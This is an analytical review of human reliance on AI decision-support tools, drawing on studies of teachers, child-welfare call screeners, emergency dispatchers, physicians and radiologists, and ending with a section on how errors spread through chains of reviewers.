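Attitudes to AI did predict performance. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a questionnaire about AI and automation. Those with more favourable views missed more errors and were less accurate, even after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. Sceptics caught more errors but also changed more correct figures. The study did not assign these attitudes at random, so they may partly reflect other differences between the participants.

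### Who the advice is said to come from

Another experiment changed only the stated source of the advice, keeping the advice itself and the work of rejecting it the same. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's answers with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. They told some teachers that the grade came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI grading system. The suggestion was always wrong. It was too harsh for the teachers who saw work that deserved 8 and too lenient for those who saw work that deserved 2. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, so working out the right grade took only simple arithmetic.

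| Average distance from the right grade | Labelled as human | Labelled as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion too harsh (right grade 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Suggestion too lenient (right grade 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers corrected the harsh grade less fully when they thought it came from an AI. The averages in the table differ by about 14 per cent. After adjustment for teachers' characteristics, the difference was 0.30 points, which Goulas and colleagues report as a 22 per cent increase. The label made no significant difference to how teachers corrected the lenient grade, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. A combined analysis did find a significant difference between the harsh and lenient cases.

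The label's effect was small compared with the error that remained under either label. Even when the harsh grade supposedly came from a colleague, teachers' grades were on average 1.38 points from the right one, nearly half of the original three-point error. No group graded without a suggestion, so some of that distance may reflect the teachers' own views of what the work deserved.

Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to perceived ability. They argue that teachers let the AI's grade stand when it was harsh because they thought the AI more competent than a colleague. This contradicts the ratings in the same article, where teachers rated the AI's ability lower than the colleague's in both situations, though by less when the grade was harsh. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing their grades, so the ratings could partly be justifications for those choices.

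The effect of the AI label was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues warn that the differences between these groups are uncertain. Still, the result for technologically confident teachers resembles Beck and colleagues' finding that people who liked AI missed more errors.

Other experiments suggest that the effect of an AI label varies. The trust game and the experiment with physicians described earlier gave conflicting results. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,601 Americans and found that messages were no less persuasive when labeled as AI-generated (*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*). A hospital therefore can't assume that the words "suggested by AI" will make nurses more careful.

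### Defaults in the Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, screens real reports of child neglect and abuse with a tool that combines scores, labels and defaults. When someone calls the county's hotline, a call screener gathers information and recommends whether to screen the report in (send it for investigation) or screen it out. A supervisor makes the final decision. Since August 2016, both have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives each report a score from 1 to 20.

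The Allegheny County Department of Human Services explains the tool in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, published in April 2024. The tool uses administrative records, such as earlier reports to child welfare, to estimate the probability that a judge will order a child removed from home within two years. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again. The county dropped that prediction because repeat reports can have causes other than serious abuse or neglect.

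The score is a ranking. In the original version, the developers divided the predicted probabilities into 20 equal-sized groups, so a child who scored 20 was in the top 5 per cent but was not necessarily twice as likely to be removed as a child who scored 10. Each report received the score of the highest-scoring child involved.

As of April 2024, the county was still using the tool, with these rules:

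| Score and children's ages | What the screener sees | Decision already selected |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20, with at least one child under 16 | "High-risk protocol" | Screen in |
| 1 to 12, with all children 7 or older | "Low-risk protocol" | Screen out |
| Anything else | The score | None |

A report with a score of 10 about children aged 8 and 11 therefore starts as a screen-out. If a four-year-old also lived in the home, the screener would see the 10 and no option would be selected in advance. Supervisors can override both defaults and, according to the county, regularly do. The investigator never sees the score, so it cannot directly influence the later decision to open a case or remove a child.

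Like Adam and colleagues' flags, the middle scores describe a risk and leave the action open. The two protocols are closer to recommendations, and they make one decision easier to enter than the other. They also hide the score, so the screener cannot tell whether a low-risk report scored 1 or 12. Knowing the score would help a screener who has mildly worrying evidence, since it should take less evidence to justify an override at a score of 12 than at a score of 1.

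The first version of the rule applied only to high scores. If a child's predicted risk of removal scored 18 or more, staff saw a "mandatory screen-in" label, but the investigation was not mandatory. Staff needed a supervisor's approval to screen the report out, but not to screen it in. The rule did not make it harder to investigate a family with a low score.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared decisions from before and after the tool's introduction, using 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017. It left out reports that the law required the county to investigate and those about families already under investigation. Before the tool, workers screened in 58 per cent of the reports that would have qualified for the mandatory label, and afterwards they screened in 71 per cent of those that qualified. The overall screen-in rate stayed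 at about 45 per cent, probably because the county was already investigating as many reports as it could. The tool therefore seems to have changed which families the county investigated more than how many.

This increase does not measure the effect of the default alone, because the score, the label and the approval requirement arrived together. Workers may have responded to the information, to the word "mandatory" or to the trouble of getting approval. Separating these effects would require showing the same score to some workers with the label and to others without it.

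Workers still overrode the tool often, screening in only 66 per cent of the reports that carried the mandatory label. The county's summary cites an earlier study by Chouldechova and colleagues in which supervisors overrode the label in about a quarter of such cases.

### Decisions when the score was wrong

A technical fault gave De-Arteaga and colleagues an unusual chance to see whether workers noticed wrong scores. During the tool's first months, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool calculated scores from incomplete histories. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with those workers had seen. Most of the displayed scores were equal or close to the recalculated ones, but some were far off.

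Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers screened in almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. Investigators, who did not see the score, later opened cases for more than half of the screened-in reports in the first group and 15 per cent of those in the second. This is good evidence that the workers were picking out families who needed help, and so avoiding omission errors.

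Workers were less successful at avoiding commission errors. When the tool wrongly displayed the mandatory label, they screened in 57 per cent of the reports for investigation, compared with 66 per cent of all reports that carried the label, so they evidently recognised some of the mistakes. It is unclear how many they would have investigated without the label. Many of these reports probably had true scores just below 18, and investigating some of them may have been sensible. When the displayed score was too high but below the highest range, workers showed little sign of correcting for it.

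Workers screened in about the same share of reports that should have had the mandatory label whatever score they saw, even if it was more than 12 points too low. This suggests that falsely low scores did not influence them. Yet the screen-in rate for such reports rose by 13 percentage points when the county introduced the tool, which suggests that scores did influence them. Using the tool may have taught workers which histories to worry about, so they recognised them even when the score was wrong. The reports with the largest scoring errors may also have contained unusually serious allegations.

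The recalculated score is also imperfect, because some information changed after the original decision, such as who the alleged perpetrator was. If an investigation added information that raised the recalculated score, workers would look better at spotting high-risk families than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes affected scores much less than the false zeros did.

The workers could look up the records that the tool had misread, and many had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Staff elsewhere may lack these advantages, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. The study's data also predate the current protocols, which hide the score and select a decision in advance.

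### What call screeners say about the tool

Interviews help explain how workers noticed mistakes. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors. The workers based their decisions mainly on the details of the allegation and what might lie behind it, while the tool's data recorded only broad categories, such as neglect or parent-child conflict.

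In one case, the score seemed high mainly because the tool had included the record of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child, so the workers overrode it. In another, the score was low, but the workers screened the report in because the caller had described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative who was not in the tool's data. They also discounted high scores that they thought came from separated parents repeatedly reporting each other, since each report could raise the score.

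Workers may make these overrides even when the score is right, because the tool predicts removal over two years, while they have to decide whether the present allegation calls for an investigation. A family can have a high long-term risk even if today's report is trivial or malicious. The share of scores workers override is therefore a poor measure of how much they trust the tool, as De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out.

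Most of the workers knew little about how the tool calculated its scores, although some had used it for years. One call screener asked the interviewer to explain it. The county had deliberately told workers little because it feared they would change what they entered to get the score they wanted. They learned by experience, and some made a game of guessing the score before it appeared. This may have taught them when to expect a high score, but it could also have left them with false beliefs about what caused it.

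According to the county's summary, some workers also told Kawakami and colleagues that they felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing. In the dispatch example, k represents this pressure and extra work. Interviews with 13 people cannot show how often either one changed a decision, but they do show that workers can feel pressured by a default they have the right to override.

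### Racial disparities with and without the tool

Two studies of the Allegheny tool reached seemingly opposite conclusions about what reduced racial disparities. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues credited the workers. They calculated that the gap between the screen-in rates for Black and white children would have been 20 per cent if the algorithm had decided alone, but was 9 per cent in the workers' actual decisions. Rittenhouse and colleagues (2023), whose results appear in the county's summary, credited the tool, estimating that it reduced the gap among the highest-risk reports from 10.6 to 1.8 per cent.

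Cheng and colleagues compared workers who had the tool with the tool alone, so their comparison cannot show whether introducing the tool helped. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared workers who had the tool with workers before its introduction, using reports that the tool did not affect to account for other changes over the same period. Their comparison cannot show whether the workers' overrides helped. Both studies can be right if workers and the tool together produced a smaller gap than either did separately.

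They also measured different gaps. Cheng and colleagues' figures cover all Black and white children, while the fall from 10.6 to 1.8 concerns only those with similarly high scores. Suppose 30 of every 100 Black children and 20 of every 100 white children have high scores. If workers screen in 70 per cent of high-scoring children and 40 per cent of the others, regardless of race, there is no gap among children with similar scores. But overall they screen in 49 per cent of Black children and 46 per cent of white children, a gap of 3 points. An algorithm that screened in only the high-scoring children would produce a gap of 10 points.

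In this example, the workers' gap is smaller than the algorithm's only because they follow the score loosely, not because they corrected mistakes in it. A smaller gap alone therefore does not show that workers recognised and corrected racial bias. Showing this also requires evidence about which scores they overrode and why.

According to Allegheny County's summary, the tool reduced the overall screen-in gap by 46 per cent in Rittenhouse and colleagues' study and by 32 per cent in one by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince. De-Arteaga and colleagues, who examined only the first 17 months, found no significant change in disparities. The county runs the tool and has an interest in defending it, though its summary also includes the workers' complaints.

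A smaller racial gap in investigations doesn't prove that decisions improved, since the county could close it by investigating more white families unnecessarily. Accuracy is also hard to judge because the tool predicts removal from home, which the child welfare system and the courts decide. If they have treated Black families more harshly in the past, a tool that predicts removals accurately will reproduce that treatment in its scores.

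Grimon and Mills (2022) avoided some of these problems by testing a similar call-screening tool in a randomised trial in Larimer County, Colorado. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, the tool halved the gap between Black and white children's screen-in rates and reduced the gap in hospital admissions for injuries by 56 per cent. Random assignment makes it unlikely that changes in policy or in the families reported explain the results. Hospital admissions for injuries also depend less on the agency's decisions than removals do. But the department's summary gives only relative reductions, without the underlying rates or margins of error. If few children in the trial went to hospital, the 56 per cent could be very imprecise.

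## When staff discount the recommendation

Call screeners in Allegheny County overrode some scores that were wrong. Staff also reject correct recommendations, so even accurate software can leave decisions almost unchanged. Few researchers have measured how often this happens in real triage work. In *AI-enabled decision support systems for patient triage*, a review of software for triage nurses, Hong, Crowder and colleagues describe the software's effect on patients as poorly defined. The best evidence comes from three randomised trials, two in ambulance dispatch and one in an emergency department.

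### Cardiac-arrest alerts in Copenhagen

A dispatcher has to recognise a cardiac arrest from what the caller tells her before she has reason to talk the caller through chest compressions. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested software that monitored emergency calls in Copenhagen. Every second, it recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest from the conversation so far. Once the probability passed a set threshold, the software could show an alert on the dispatcher's main screen. The dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics, were free to ignore the alert. If they accepted it, they were instructed to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately.

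The software processed 169,049 calls between September 2018 and December 2019. The researchers randomly divided 5,242 of the calls it flagged into two groups and showed the alert in only one. They analysed only 654 of these calls, mainly because most of the rest did not involve a cardiac arrest.

Dispatchers recognised 93.1 per cent of the arrests when they could see the alert and 90.5 per cent when they could not, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.15). They took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest in both groups. On average, this was 20 seconds after the alert appeared or, in the group with hidden alerts, 22 seconds after it would have appeared. Most dispatchers therefore seem to have carried on with their usual questions whether or not an alert appeared.

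Across all the calls it processed, the software detected more arrests than the dispatchers did, but most of its alerts were false.

| | Software | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests recognised (sensitivity) | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Other calls correctly left unflagged (specificity) | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Share of suspected arrests that were real (positive predictive value) | 17.8% | 55.8% |

Dispatchers missed 22 cardiac arrests despite the alert. Blomberg and colleagues attribute the result to dispatchers not complying with the alerts. They write that they should have trained the dispatchers more, and they recommend reducing false alerts.

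However, the trial had little chance of detecting a benefit. It included only arrests that the software had recognised, and these were evidently easier than average, since dispatchers recognised 90.5 per cent of them unaided. Even perfect compliance could have added only 9.5 points, but the researchers had planned the trial's size around a gain of 10. The counts give a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 2 points worse with the alerts to about 7 points better, so the alerts may have prevented anywhere from none to most of the misses.

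The same design prevented the trial from measuring omission errors. The trial included only calls that triggered an alert, so the results cannot show whether dispatchers became less watchful when the software flagged nothing.

### Whether the alerts were worth obeying

More than four in five alerts were false but, as in the earlier dispatch example, obeying them could still be the right policy. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that if dispatchers had obeyed every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances on emergency runs, an increase of 2.7 per cent. That is 28 extra runs for each extra arrest recognised, so obeying every alert was the better policy if missing an arrest is more than 28 times as harmful as sending an ambulance unnecessarily. Many people would accept that trade because the first minutes of an arrest matter so much, but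 a service with few physician-staffed vehicles might not.

These figures also suggest that the 17.8 per cent overstates how likely an alert was to be correct when the dispatcher did not already suspect an arrest, because dispatchers would have recognised many of the real arrests anyway. Among the alerts that would have changed what the dispatcher did, only about 54 in 1,573, or 3.4 per cent, were for real arrests. (The estimate is rough, because a dispatcher can send a full emergency response without recognising the arrest.) A dispatcher who heard nothing from the caller to suggest an arrest and dismissed the alert was therefore nearly always right.

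The low positive predictive value is therefore a plausible reason for the weak response, but the trial did not test this because every dispatcher worked with the same software at the same threshold. Dispatchers may also have ignored alerts because they had little training with them or were concentrating on a frightened caller.

### Choosing between waiting patients in Sweden

Dispatchers followed the software much more often in MADLAD, a trial that Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) report in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*. The trial covered cases in two Swedish regions in which an ambulance became free while at least two low-priority patients were waiting. The dispatcher selected the patients to compare on screen. In a random half of cases, the screen then marked the patient with the highest risk score, in red if the model's confidence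 was high and in orange otherwise. The dispatcher discussed the choice with the nurses who had taken the calls, then sent the ambulance.

The researchers counted a decision as correct if the ambulance went to the patient with the highest National Early Warning Score, a standard measure of how ill someone is. They calculated the score mostly from the vital signs that ambulance crews recorded on arrival. Dispatchers chose correctly in 68.3 per cent of 660 decisions with the marking and 62.5 per cent of 585 without it (odds ratio 1.28, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63, P = 0.047). Random choices would have been correct 55.7 per cent of the time, partly because ties counted as correct.

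Dispatchers sent the ambulance to the model's choice 80.9 per cent of the time when they could see it marked and 54.0 per cent of the time when it was hidden, so the marking changed about 27 decisions in 100.

Always following the model would have raised the share of correct decisions to 72.2 per cent. The dispatchers overrode it in 19.1 per cent of cases, which reduced the number of correct decisions by about four in every 100. When they overrode it, the model's choice was correct about 20 percentage points more often than theirs. The same calculation gives a difference of about 22 points for the cases where the marking changed their decision. Both figures are imprecise, but their similarity suggests that dispatchers were not good at recognising when the model was wrong.

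The colours were meant to help with this by showing when the model was confident. Its choice was correct 78.5 per cent of the time when it was confident and 67.4 per cent when it was not, but dispatchers followed it almost equally often, at 81.7 and 80.3 per cent. Using the model's choice when it was confident and the dispatchers' decisions when it was not would have produced 71.8 per cent correct decisions, no better than following the model every time.

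The measure of a correct decision may favour the model. Spangler and colleagues judged decisions by the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) because they had not trained the model to predict it, but they had weighted the parts of the model's risk score to make it behave similarly to NEWS. A dispatcher who sent the ambulance to a patient in severe pain with normal vital signs could have had a good reason and still have been counted as wrong. Some apparent under-reliance may therefore be disagreement about who needs an ambulance most.

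The improvement is also uncertain. The researchers stopped at 1,245 decisions instead of the planned 1,500 because one of them needed the results for a doctoral thesis. They estimated some missing vital signs, and they report that repeating the random part of that estimation could change whether the result was statistically significant.

The group that saw the marking also had more decisions. Spangler and colleagues suspect that dispatchers sometimes repeated a comparison when the software showed them nothing, which would suggest they wanted the advice. Dispatchers also sent ambulances sooner with the marking, at a median of 96 seconds after pressing the button, compared with 202 seconds without it. That analysis was unplanned, and it does not show whether the marking settled uncertainty or cut short a useful discussion with the nurses.

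Staff may have become less likely to follow the model over the nearly four years of the trial. The odds that they followed it fell by an estimated 2 per cent a month, or about a fifth each year, though this decline could be due to chance (P = 0.07).

### A risk score that changed one plan in 644

In the MARS-ED trial, physicians at a Dutch hospital almost never acted on the software's output. According to ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026), the researchers randomly assigned 1,303 emergency patients of internal medicine specialists to usual care with or without a score called the RISKINDEX, which uses blood tests, age and sex to estimate the risk of death within 31 days. Physicians changed their treatment plan after seeing the score for 1 of 644 patients. Hospital admissions, intensive care admissions and length of stay were similar in both groups, and 45 patients in each group died within 31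 days.

The score predicted death better than the physicians did. If one patient who died within 31 days and one who survived were chosen at random, the score would be higher for the patient who died about 84 per cent of the time. The equivalent figures for the physicians' answers to three questions were 73 to 76 per cent. *Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED)*, the trial's protocol, lists the questions: two were answered with a rating from 1 to 10, and the third was whether the physician would be surprised if the patient died within 31 days. A yes-or-no answer cannot rank patients as finely as a continuous score, so part of the gap on the third question comes from the form of the answer.

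The score matched the physicians' expectations for only 46.8 per cent of patients, so agreement does not explain why they ignored it. It was higher than they expected for 26.6 per cent and lower for 24.6 per cent, about 330 patients in total, but the physicians changed only one plan.

Timing is one possible explanation. Physicians saw the score only after they had assessed the patient and made a preliminary plan, and by then they usually had a diagnosis in mind. *Explainable machine learning models for rapid risk stratification* reports that the score was developed using blood tests from the first two hours of a visit, so it could not have been available at the triage desk.

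The score also did not recommend any action. Suppose a physician has already decided to admit a frail patient and give antibiotics. The score may accurately put the risk of death at 20 per cent when the physician expected 10, but the best treatment may still be the same. By Guo and colleagues' definition, the physician under-relied on the score only if a rational physician with the same information would have changed the plan. The trial did not establish how many plans should have changed, so the 1 in 644 shows that the score had little influence but not that the physicians were wrong.

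Predicting patients' risk of death can sometimes improve care. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a trial of 15,965 hospital patients in which software estimated the risk of death from electrocardiograms. It sent the responsible physicians a report and a warning about patients at high risk. In the group with warnings, 3.6 per cent of patients died within 90 days, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group. The benefit was mainly among patients whose electrocardiograms the software had classed as high-risk. Perhaps physicians are more likely to reassess patients when a warning singles out a few of them than when every patient gets a score. This is a guess, because the two trials also differed in their patients, software and size.

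### AI triage in three American hospitals

A much larger study, published by R. Andrew Taylor and colleagues in *NEJM AI* in 2025, found that AI advice was associated with substantial changes in triage. It covered more than 170,000 visits to three emergency departments in the north-eastern United States. Nurses saw a suggested Emergency Severity Index level with a short explanation, said whether they agreed, and entered their own level. The study compared the six months before the hospitals introduced the software with the six months after, according to *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news article that quotes the study at length.

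Nurses placed nearly 50 per cent more patients in the two least urgent levels, almost 20 per cent fewer in level 3, and almost 9 per cent fewer in the most urgent levels. Older patients became more common in the urgent levels and younger ones in the less urgent levels.

Under-triage would also shift patients towards low urgency, so the shift alone does not show an improvement. But nurses placed fewer patients in the urgent levels while identifying a larger share of those who went on to need intensive care or die in hospital, so the levels separated patients better. Critically ill patients also reached critical care more than two hours sooner. The study did not follow patients after they left the emergency department, so it does not show whether they recovered better.

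The design does not rule out other explanations. Emergency departments see different illnesses in summer and winter, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge. Staffing, hospital crowding or the Covid-19 pandemic could also have changed between the two periods. Hospitals usually train their nurses when they introduce new triage software, and the training alone may help. Random assignment, as in MADLAD, would have spread such differences evenly across the groups.

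Taylor and colleagues also compared nurses who often agreed with the software and nurses who rarely did. The high-agreement nurses generally performed better than the AI alone, while the low-agreement nurses always performed worse. Good nurses will agree with good software even if they never look at it, so this comparison doesn't show that agreeing with the software made nurses better. Suppose the software chooses correctly between two levels for 80 per cent of patients, one nurse does so for 90 per cent and another for 60 per cent, and all their errors are unrelated. Without seeing the software's recommendations, the first nurse would match them for 74 per cent of patients and the second for 56 per cent.

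Comparing the periods before and after the launch does not solve this problem, because all the nurses got the software and each then decided how often to agree with it. Taylor and colleagues likewise write that the high-agreement nurses may have had "greater clinical acumen independent of the CDS [decision-support software]". A fairer test would hide the suggestion for a random selection of each nurse's patients and measure how much better she did when she could see it.

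Comparing the nurses with the AI alone is more useful than comparing them with each other. If the nurses and the AI assessed the same patients, the low-agreement nurses would have done better on the study's measures by accepting every suggestion. The high-agreement nurses would generally have done worse, so at least some of their overrides must have been good. Telling all nurses to trust the software more would therefore help the first group and could harm the second.

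The software's manufacturer funded the study. Three of the study's researchers, Scott Levin, Ben Steinhart and Jeremiah Hinson, also worked on *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, the 2026 evaluation whose system uses the same kinds of patient information. That evaluation lists them as affiliated with Danaher Diagnostics. Commercial ties are a reason to want independent confirmation, particularly of a study without random assignment, though they do not make the results wrong.

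### How radiologists can underweight AI and still be misled

None of these studies shows how people combine a recommendation with their own evidence. Agarwal and colleagues' radiology experiment does. In two parts of it, 68 of the 227 radiologists estimated the probability of disease from the same chest X-rays with and without the AI's prediction. Agarwal and colleagues used the paired estimates to calculate how much weight the radiologists gave to each source:

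log(odds with AI) = 0.26 × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + 0.88 × log(radiologist's own odds)

If the two sources were independent, the correct weight for each would be 1. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of disease, and the AI's prediction is 16 times as likely if the disease is present as if it is absent. Giving both sources a weight of 1 puts the chance of disease at 80 per cent. With the estimated weights, she moves towards the AI's prediction but only reaches about 38 per cent.

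Open distrust does not seem to explain why the radiologists discounted the AI's predictions. Only 16 per cent of those who answered a closing survey thought the AI was inaccurate, and 13 per cent thought it unlikely to help in practice. The radiologists had seen 50 examples of its predictions before they started. Offering some of them a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

The harm came from their other mistake, treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading. Suppose 10 per cent of X-rays show a particular condition. A radiologist sees a shadow and puts the probability at 60 per cent, then learns that the AI puts it at 30. Taken alone, the AI's figure is evidence for the condition, because it is three times the usual rate. But the AI has analysed the same shadow. If it usually gives much higher figures when an X-ray looks this suspicious and the condition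 is present, then 30 per cent is evidence against the condition, and she should lower her estimate. If she treats the AI's prediction as independent, she raises her estimate instead, from 60 to about 67 per cent with the weights above.

She has given the AI's recommendation only about a quarter of the proper weight. If the condition is absent, the recommendation has still moved her judgment in the wrong direction, which is harmful deference in this case even though she discounts the AI on average.

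Agarwal and colleagues sorted the radiologists' assessments by how misleading the AI's prediction would be to someone who ignored this overlap. They measured error as the distance between the probability the radiologist gave and the specialist panel's verdict, counted as 0 or 100 per cent.

| The AI's prediction, taken as independent evidence | Share of assessments | Actual change in error with AI (points) | Change if combined correctly (points) |
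|---|---|---|---|
| Points the right way and is not too strong | 25.1% | −9.5 | −20.8 |
| Points the right way but is too strong | 52.4% | +3.2 | −1.0 |
| Points the wrong way | 22.5% | +4.2 | −8.5 |

The gain in the top row almost exactly cancels the losses in the other two, so the AI made no difference on average. The radiologists' estimates still moved significantly closer to its predictions, though a hospital that looked only at the average might conclude that they had ignored the AI.

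The weights describe the group, and individuals varied widely. About 48 per cent of the radiologists improved with the AI. Agarwal and colleagues did not preregister this model of the radiologists' reasoning, although it matched the pattern of gains and losses better than the alternatives they tried. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, told Radiology Today that radiologists sometimes defer too much to AI and sometimes discount its valid findings.

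Given how the radiologists behaved, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that the best arrangement would give most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction. If radiologists learned to combine the AI's prediction with their own reading correctly, the best arrangement would give many more cases to a radiologist with AI.

### What separates over-reliance from under-reliance

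The quality of the advice may explain much of the contrast between laboratory and field. Researchers who study automation bias often plant errors or choose cases in which the system fails, so people who give the advice moderate weight appear to over-rely on it. In MADLAD and Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, the software was better than most of the people using it, so giving it similar weight looks like under-reliance. Wiczorek and Meyer's students gave a good aid too little weight and a poor one too much in the same task. The Swedish dispatchers likewise followed confident and unconfident predictions almost equally. People may adjust too little to how good the advice is. This is conjecture, since the studies measured weight in different ways, and it cannot explain why the Dutch physicians hardly responded to the advice.

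There is better evidence that the form of the advice matters. Adam and colleagues randomly assigned participants to receive recommendations or flags, and participants followed the recommendations more than the flags. The field trials fit this pattern only partly. The Swedish marking answered a question the dispatcher had just asked, and the dispatcher had to send the ambulance to somebody. The Dutch score did not include a recommended action. But the Copenhagen alert came with clear instructions, and it did not measurably change what dispatchers did.

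Timing probably matters too. The clinicians in the Columbia research deferred more to a language model when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view, whereas the Dutch physicians saw their score after making a plan. But staff can under-rely on AI without forming a view first. Many of Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists saw the AI's prediction and the X-ray together, and the AI still did not improve their performance on average.

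False alarms are the least certain explanation, although they are the most obvious one given Copenhagen's figures. A dispatch centre could test this explanation by randomly varying the threshold at which the software shows an alert. If dispatchers discount alerts because most are false, they should respond to a larger share of the true ones when the threshold is higher. The centre would also have to count the arrests that no longer triggered an alert, because a higher threshold could improve compliance and still leave more arrests unrecognised.

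## How a recommendation travels up an escalation chain

Most of the staff in these trials made the decision themselves. In many organisations, though, a case passes through several people, and each sees what the previous one decided. A second opinion is most useful when it draws on different evidence, which is less likely if everyone has seen the same software label.

### What each person sees

Suppose an online platform uses a model to look for threats of violence in users' messages.

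| Step | Information available | Result sent to the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The messages | "Likely threat" |
| First reviewer | The messages, the label and perhaps the account's history | "Escalated: credible threat" |
| Senior reviewer | The label, the first reviewer's decision and a summary, plus the messages if she opens them | A referral to the police |
| Police officer | The referral and a few quoted messages, plus any police records | – |

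The referral may mention an automated detection and two staff reviews. If both reviewers simply accepted the label, the detection is the only separate finding, but the officer could easily count three.

Suppose the model is as accurate as the dispatch software described earlier and real threats are as rare as critical calls, so that 22 per cent of flags are correct. If the first reviewer escalates everything the model flags, her decision adds no information and the probability of a real threat is still 22 per cent. But a senior reviewer who mistook her decision for an independent finding of the same accuracy would multiply the odds by 28 a second time and put the probability at 89 per cent. An officer who made the same mistake about the senior reviewer's decision would put it at more than 99 per cent.

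The first reviewer's decision is more informative if she rejects some flags for good reasons. If she escalates 90 per cent of the correct flags and 30 per cent of the false ones, her escalation triples the odds that a flag is correct, raising the probability from 22 to 46 per cent. A senior reviewer therefore needs to know how often the first reviewer disagrees with the model, because an escalation from someone who approves 99 flags in 100 adds almost no evidence that the flag is correct.

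Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists treated overlapping evidence as independent, which researchers call correlation neglect. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models the problem mathematically and finds that a more capable AI can make a person working with it less accurate. The model includes only one person, so applying it to a chain of reviewers is an extrapolation.

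The label may also lead the first reviewer to gather less evidence. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that participants put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. Participants also gave the predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information. If reviewers behave the same way, their agreement with the label adds the least independent evidence when the model is most confident.

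### When two reviewers share a label

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10 per cent of serious cases. Both see every case, and either can escalate it, so a case is lost only if both miss it:

chance that both miss = chance that the first misses × chance that the second misses what the first missed

If two reviewers each miss 10 per cent of serious cases and their errors are independent, 1 per cent of serious cases get past both (0.1 × 0.1). Out of 1,000 serious cases, the first reviewer misses 100 and the second misses 10 of those. If the second repeats half of the first's misses because both saw the same label, 50 cases get past both, or 5 per cent.

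This can happen even if the reviewers never see each other's decisions. Suppose the model wrongly labels 100 of the 1,000 serious cases as low-risk. Each reviewer misses 70 of these and 30 of the other 900. Working separately, they would both miss about 49 of the mislabelled cases and one of the others, or about 50 in all. Each reviewer's miss rate is still 10 per cent, so a manager who checked them one at a time would not notice the problem.

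Skitka's flight-simulator experiments provide some evidence that partners miss the same events, since pairs of students did not miss significantly fewer unannounced events than students working alone. The average was 1.85 missed events out of six, but pairs would have missed only about 0.6 if partners' misses had been unrelated. But the partners worked side by side, so they may have relied on each other as well as on the aid.

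Reviewers can also make the same mistakes without a label, because some cases are hard for everyone. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,854 American adults and six AI reasoning models chose which of two social media posts was more likely to break a content policy. It reports that people and models responded similarly to difficulty. So when two moderators wrongly approve the same post, its label is not necessarily the reason.

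In many chains, the senior reviewer sees only the cases that the first reviewer escalates, so she cannot catch the ones the first reviewer missed, and she may dismiss some of the others. Suppose each reviewer alone would miss 100 of 1,000 serious cases. If their errors are independent, the senior reviewer dismisses 90 of the 900 serious cases she sees, and the chain misses 190 in total, or 19 per cent. If half of their misses overlap, she dismisses only 50, and the chain misses 150. Shared errors therefore reduce the number of missed cases in this kind of chain. But they increase false alarms, because the senior reviewer is more likely to approve a mistaken escalation if the same label misled them both.

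*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) presents an illustrative model of such a chain in computer security, where human analysts review alerts raised by software. The software detects 98.4 per cent of attacks and has a false-alarm rate of 14.3 per cent, while the analysts recognise 90 per cent of the attacks they review. If the analysts check every alert, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.7 per cent, but the detection rate also falls, to 88.5 per cent. If they have time to check only 12 per cent of the alerts and the rest lead straight to action, the false-alarm rate is 12.6 per cent and the detection rate is 97.1 per cent.

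### Dismissed cases and missing outcomes

Organisations usually review a case again only if it was escalated, which distorts their records of their own performance. Suppose a hotline receives 10,000 reports, of which 100 are serious. The first reviewer escalates 80 of the serious reports and 120 others. The senior reviewer checks all 200 and correctly identifies the 120 false alarms. Nobody looks again at the 20 serious reports among the 9,800 dismissed, and only two of them come to light later, so the hotline's records show 120 false alarms but only two missed cases.

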